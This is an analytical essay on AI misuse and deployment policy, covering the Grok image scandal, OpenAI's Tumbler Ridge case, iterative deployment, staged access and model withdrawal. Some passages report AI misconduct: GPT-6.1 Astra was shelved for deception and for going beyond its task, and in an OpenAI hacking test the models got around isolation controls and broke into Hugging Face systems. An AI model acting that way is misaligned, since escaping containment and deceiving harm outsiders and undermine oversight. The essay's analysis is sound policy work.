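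The law also required X to assess such risks. British rules oblige a platform to update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service, and Ofcom is examining whether X did. In the EU, X has filed three annual reports on the risks of its service. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of them mentions Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

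Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed the guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, xAI did not lack information, and it learned little from releasing the feature that it could not have found out beforehand. The misuse was easy to notice because the pictures were public. X failed at the third step, taking 16 days to apply a fix that did not cover the app or the website. At the average rate CCDH measured, each day of delay before the first restriction meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

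### What OpenAI detected before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in British Columbia, and staff reviewed and banned it. The account's conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old behind the account killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself, DW reported.

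Roughly a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm critical of OpenAI, but OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports.

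The company's rule allowed a referral only for an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI said its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". The detection was correct and the ban followed the rules, but neither addressed the risk that the person might become violent later. Closing the account also ended, or should have ended, OpenAI's ability to see what that person was thinking.

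She had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but OpenAI found the account only after the police had made her name public. Seven more months of conversations could have given reviewers new evidence, including evidence of the planning they had not seen in June. OpenAI could have discovered this weakness before the tragedy by having employees get themselves banned and open new accounts, then counting how many the system recognised.

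### What OpenAI changed

Under the looser rule in OpenAI's letter, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds at which its software flags violence. It wrote that under the new rule it would refer the account it had banned in June.

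That last claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people who made it already knew what had happened. To test the new rule fairly, OpenAI would need reviewers to apply it to a mix of old cases, including this one, without knowing the outcomes, and count how many others they would refer.

OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months" before the letter, so some of the change may predate the shooting. If the looser rule was already in force by January, applying it to accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old one might have led to a referral in time. On 5 March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked for almost the same thing when he told OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). Ministers had already threatened to legislate if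 the company did not change its practices, and by April Canada's AI safety institute had access to its protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

Later changes concern what ChatGPT tells people. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would limit the details it gives about past mass attacks, including the weapons used, for users of any age. *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT would also respond more cautiously after warning signs in recent conversations. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT advising the shooter to "be clever about it", which suggests that the decision not to call the police may not have been the only failure.

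Outsiders will find it hard to judge any of this because the conversations remain private. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In November, it asked a judge to dismiss the victims' lawsuits and keep the chats sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

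The province may be right about the telephone call, but what the police could have done in June 2025 depends on what they would have found, and eight months is a long time. Without the conversations, it is impossible to tell whether the reviewers made a bad decision or a reasonable one that turned out terribly.

### The cost of reporting more users to the police

A case in Florida shows that a referral can lead to an arrest and a guilty plea. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. Police checked on the woman, who had saved many harassing messages from him, and arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.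 The police in this case had a known person to protect and evidence besides the chats, but many referrals will offer neither.

Deciding whom to refer to the police is difficult because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose reviewers see 50,000 accounts with violent conversations in a year, and 50 of those users are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 200 people to the police, ten of whom are planning an attack. Under a looser rule, they refer 5,000, including 40 planners. The looser rule finds 30 more planners, but the police also investigate another 4,770 people who were planning nothing, or 159 for each extra planner found.

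Preventing thirty attacks might well justify that, but these numbers are invented, and the harms of wider reporting are real. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person. Someone who writes violent fiction, or confides an ugly thought to get rid of it, may end up with a police record. Others will keep such thoughts from ChatGPT or take them to a model that nobody monitors, leaving OpenAI with no warning to pass on. In response to the shooting, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for more openness from AI companies instead of wider reporting.

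Companies can also take steps between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI can already alert the parents of some teenagers who seem to be in acute distress, and in April it announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact. These options intrude less, but they do little good when the relative who receives the alert does not take it seriously or is the intended victim.

Someone has to read the conversations, whatever the rule. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. A looser rule without more reviewers would mean hastier decisions and probably more mistakes of both kinds.

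To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many of OpenAI's 200 or so referrals a quarter lead the police to a real threat, and how many of the people it decides not to report later hurt someone. Only the police can supply the first number, and the second will always be incomplete.

### Why two cases cannot give a failure rate

Both cases became famous because they went badly. If the person OpenAI banned in June 2025 had never hurt anyone, nobody outside the company would have heard of the account. The public record does not show what share of people banned for violent conversations go on to attack someone. One in 20 would be a disastrous record, while one in 100,000 would mean that such conversations predict almost nothing. Similarly, an image feature that was properly tested and fixed before launch would have produced no scandal to study.

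The two cases also can't show how much outside pressure achieves in general. Pressure preceded the main changes at X and many of those at OpenAI, but companies announce the changes they make under pressure and may not disclose problems they find and fix on their own. Both harms were also obvious once they had happened, whereas fraud and hacking are often harder to notice, and a company may never find out that it helped a fraudster.

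## The case for and against iterative deployment

OpenAI opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside developers in June 2020 and found that it had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had built its defences mainly against risks such as propaganda and malware. It then stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, including some who promoted dubious medical products or acted out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past propagandists had written long articles. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on violations, and the company came to believe that short posts could be more dangerous.

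This is good evidence that real use reveals things planning misses, since OpenAI had consulted outside experts before release and still guessed wrong. OpenAI's count of misuse may overrepresent crude cases, because spam is easier to recognise than careful propaganda. But OpenAI had been looking for propaganda and found a lot of other misuse.

### How OpenAI's argument developed

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) discusses preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company argued that gradual releases let people adapt and governments write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". It also wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations. If a company developed five generations of AI in secret and released only the last, society would face five generations of new dangers at once, without having practised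 on the weaker systems.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that laboratory testing could not replace iterative deployment because testing cannot predict all the ways people will abuse a model. By 2025, OpenAI was writing that, if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), calls iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". Altman adds that it is not the company's only safety strategy and expects periods when serious problems must be solved before work goes further. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, makes a newer argument based on defence. It urges governments and AI companies to give security staff advanced models so that they can fix weak software before most attackers have the same abilities.

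OpenAI has never defended releasing systems regardless of the risk. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Lehane (2026) promises in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. By late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So the dispute is mostly about when to stop releasing and who decides.

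### Objections

People who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's terms, but the victims of a fraud written with it never agreed to the risk, and neither did the women whom Grok depicted undressed. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that a user's interests and society's can diverge. Its example was automated copywriting, which helps the people who sell text but can degrade the information everyone else reads. Driving also endangers people who never agreed to it, so lack of consent alone does not make deployment wrong. But drivers follow rules that others wrote, while AI companies, as Lehane acknowledges, largely set their own rules for the gravest risks.

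Commercial pressure makes this worse. Several people who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 post later criticised the company in public. One was Jan Leike, whose departure in May 2024 led Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to defend the company's commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Another was Miles Brundage, who thought OpenAI's 2025 statement favoured release too strongly.

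Fortune reported that Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The 2025 statement presents the early caution over GPT-2 as the opposite of iterative deployment. Yet OpenAI gradually released more capable versions of GPT-2, and Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* treats it as a case study in controlled sharing. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced. He may be right, but a precaution against an uncertain danger isn't a mistake just because the danger never appeared.

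OpenAI has an internal check, its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject the advice. A board committee oversees these leaders, but they are also responsible for revenue, so outsiders have reason to want someone else to make the decision.

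Some harm is also permanent. OpenAI can retrain a model in a week, but it cannot make someone forget how to produce a nerve agent, and nobody can make stolen medical records private again.

Misuse of one model may also be a poor guide to misuse of the next. In 2022 OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had worried too much about a few dramatic risks and too little about spam. Three years later, Anthropic exposed a data-extortion campaign that a criminal had run with Claude Code, which suggests that the early worry about AI-assisted hacking was premature rather than wrong. OpenAI's lessons about running a monitoring system probably carried over to later models much better than its lessons about which misuse was common.

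The argument about adaptation has a similar weakness, because small steps give society time to adapt only if they are far enough apart. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September 2026 and planned another Astra for October. In the same month, Lehane warned that AI's abilities could outpace the institutions responsible for governing it.

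### How much harm happens before the fix

The cost of learning from misuse after release depends on how often it happens, how bad it is and how long it lasts:

Expected harm before the fix = misuses per day × average harm × detection lag in days

The detection lag, counted here from the model's release, includes the wait until the company notices a case and the time it then needs for a repair. If the company notices a share q of cases, an average of 1 ÷ q cases will happen up to and including the first one it notices. More will happen during the repair. The formula therefore becomes:

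Expected harm before the fix = average harm ÷ q + misuses per day × average harm × repair time in days

The table applies this to two invented kinds of misuse.

| | Small frauds | Catastrophic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 a day | One every 1,000 days |
| Harm per case | $100 | $10 billion |
| Share of cases noticed | 1% | 100% |
| Harm up to the first noticed case | $10,000 | $10 billion |
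| Harm during a 30-day repair | $3 million | $300 million |
| Harm during a 3-day repair | $300,000 | $30 million |

Cutting the repair from 30 days to three prevents about 90% of the total fraud losses but less than 3% of the losses from attacks. The rapid repairs that researchers have achieved in experiments are therefore valuable against frequent misuse and almost beside the point for catastrophes, where nearly all the harm comes from the first case. (If the company retires the model before an attack happens, it avoids the loss but also learns nothing about the danger.)

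Small harms can add up to large losses when few of them are detected. If the company noticed only one fraud in 100,000, victims would lose an average of $10 million by the time it noticed the first case. Learning after release therefore suits misuse that is frequent, limited in harm and easy to see, such as crude spam. It is less suited to hidden fraud and very poorly suited to misuse involving weapons.

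Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly answer that companies also learn from failed attempts at misuse. When a model refuses a request for help with a weapon, the company can learn about the attempt without anyone being harmed. But this works only if the safeguards were already good enough to stop the attempt, and companies most need to know about the attempts their safeguards don't stop.

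### What an absence of catastrophes proves

A long period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Let p be the chance that a single use of a model leads to a catastrophe. If uses are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in n uses is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

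(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 million uses without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100 million. At that rate, 10 billion further uses would bring 300 catastrophes on average. However long a model has gone without a catastrophe, that record alone cannot rule out a rate that would bring three over the same amount of further use, a number that would be trivial for spam.

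The calculation assumes that the company would know about every catastrophe its model had contributed to. If it would recognise only a share r, its recall, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (r × n)

If only 10% of cases are identified, the 300 possible catastrophes become 3,000. People would notice a deadly epidemic, but they might never learn that a chatbot helped cause it. The delay between misuse and harm also weakens the record, because if a weapon takes a year to build, the past year's conversations cannot yet be counted as safe.

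The figure of 300 is an upper limit. Hardly anyone expects that many catastrophes, for reasons such as the difficulty of laboratory work and the small number of people who want to kill at random. The calculation shows only that the clean record does not by itself establish that catastrophes are unlikely.

A new model resets n to zero if it can do dangerous things that the old one could not. Billions of safe conversations with earlier models are therefore weak evidence about the risk from GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" in cyber capability. A minor update that mainly improves the writing style need not reset n completely. But a company that wants to carry over the old record should have to show that the new model's dangerous abilities are similar to the old one's.

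A large number of uses can also make the evidence of safety look stronger than it is, because nearly all conversations are harmless. If one in a million involves a serious attempt to cause mass harm, 100 million conversations contain only 100 attempts. Even if all of them failed, the success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the next 10 billion conversations could lead to up to 300 catastrophes, or 3,000 if news of one success made attempts ten times as common.

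### Staged access

A company can release a model to a small group first, which is a middle course between releasing it to everyone and withholding it. OpenAI gave GPT-3 to a private group, then to people on a waiting list, and dropped the list once it was more confident in its ability to detect misuse. Anthropic let the launch partners in its Project Glasswing use a model called Mythos Preview for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

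In the example above, giving the model to only 1% of users would cut the fraud losses during a 30-day repair from $3 million to $30,000. If the misuse fell in proportion, a catastrophic attack would happen about once every 274 years instead of once every three. The limited release is much safer, but the company would learn almost nothing about such attacks from it. It would learn even less about misuse if it chose the users carefully, because a firm that maintains hospital software is unlikely to use Mythos for extortion.

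For severe misuse, then, staged access mainly gains time for defence. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which security staff can use advanced AI to find weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. The value of that window depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws, not only on how many the model finds. OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. A volunteer who receives 500 reports of flaws in a week, for example, may be able to fix only ten.

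Letting the company decide who gets the head start also creates a fairness problem. Large organisations with security departments are easier to vet than small charities or independent researchers, who may need the protection just as much.

### Identity checks

Identity checks let a company give dangerous abilities to some users and withhold them from others. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access that safeguards on some of its models would otherwise restrict. This approach suits work such as searching for software flaws, which defenders and attackers do in much the same way.

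Checks also make it harder for a banned person to return under a new email address, though they do little against stolen API keys. A malicious applicant can still pass them. One of the students in the group that attacked about 50 organisations had interned at a security company and might have looked like a legitimate applicant.

Part of the burden falls on honest users, who have to give personal documents to a company that also stores their conversations. This seems reasonable for a tool that can break into well-protected computers but excessive for one that helps with homework.

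### Tests before release

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its words, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without asking for directions. The company found these problems in internal testing, before they could harm any customers.

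This is evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine whether a model is released. OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for the following month, and Gangwar notes that the company had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help. But one decision is not enough to establish how strict OpenAI's standard for release is, or how often a model has barely met it. The case also concerns a model misbehaving on its own, which is easier to test for than misuse. Testers can observe how a model behaves on a task, but they have to guess how thousands of criminals will try to use it.

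Tests are especially useful for misuse so severe that a company should not wait to learn about it from victims. Testers can make 10,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, whereas the 100 million conversations in the earlier example contained only 100 such attempts. If all 10,000 fail, the success rate of similar attempts is probably below 0.03%, compared with the 3% limit from ordinary use. The lower limit may not hold for real attackers, who may be more skilled or more patient than the testers.

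AI models need monitoring after release, however thoroughly they have been tested. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that people can extend a model's abilities in ways that testers did not foresee by combining it with other tools. They compare AI with medicines, which regulators monitor after approval so that they can add warnings or withdraw a drug. Their evidence from other industries also favours monitoring that leads to a definite response. Hospital incident reporting, for example, works best when it triggers standard corrections.

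The comparison with medicines only partly supports iterative deployment. A drug company has to satisfy an independent regulator before it sells a drug, and it begins with trials on people who have agreed to take part.

Testing can also cause harm. In one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. So keeping a model from the public does not by itself protect outsiders, and a dangerous test needs strong containment in place before it starts.

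### Waiting periods

Delaying a release is useful only if someone uses the time to test or improve the model. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the US government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A month is long enough to run many tests but may be too short to fix the problems they reveal.

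Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different delay in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

This delay is mainly aimed at AI that speeds up its own development, not at criminals. It could still help a company learn from misuse if customers were using the stronger model during the wait, because the company would have more time to apply those lessons before the next model arrived. Ninety days is enough to notice common fraud and test a fix, but far too short for slower harms such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which happened eight months after OpenAI's ban.

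Waiting also has drawbacks. A model that finds software flaws can be used to protect hospitals as well as to attack them, and a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't wait. In 2023 OpenAI itself asked for effective worldwide governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead", which is a good argument for applying any waiting period to every leading developer.

### Withdrawing a model

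A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by that evening the company had taken both offline. It disabled the models for every customer because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

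The withdrawal stopped further use within hours and let Anthropic add a new safeguard before the models returned. But customers lost nearly three weeks of access over a technique that, according to Anthropic, had revealed nothing dangerous. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not explain the security concern or follow a transparent legal process. Clear rules would make it harder for a government to act arbitrarily or for a company to keep selling a dangerous model while it argued with the government.

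Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a recent example. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so more than four-fifths of the increase remained. If someone now finds a dangerous use, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

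For those copies, the repair time in the formula for expected harm is as long as anyone keeps using them. At 1,000 frauds a day and $100 each, losses would total about $3 million if the repair took 30 days, but more than $180 million over five years without one.

Some monitoring of open-weight models remains possible because many people use them through cloud companies, which Stein and colleagues note still receive the usage data. These companies could close an abusive customer's account, but they cannot monitor or cut off a criminal who runs the model on privately owned hardware.

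Open weights have benefits that a hosted model cannot fully match. A hospital can use the model while keeping patient records on its own computers, and no foreign government can switch the model off overnight, which did happen to Anthropic's customers. For models with modest abilities, these benefits may well outweigh the danger. Lehane expects open models to approach the abilities of today's leading systems, so a company that withholds its model may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. That delay is still useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

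A developer that plans to release a model's weights could first offer the model only as a hosted service and watch how people misuse it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. In twelve days, a company might detect some crude misuse, but it would have little time to investigate it, retrain the model and test the fix before losing control of the copies.
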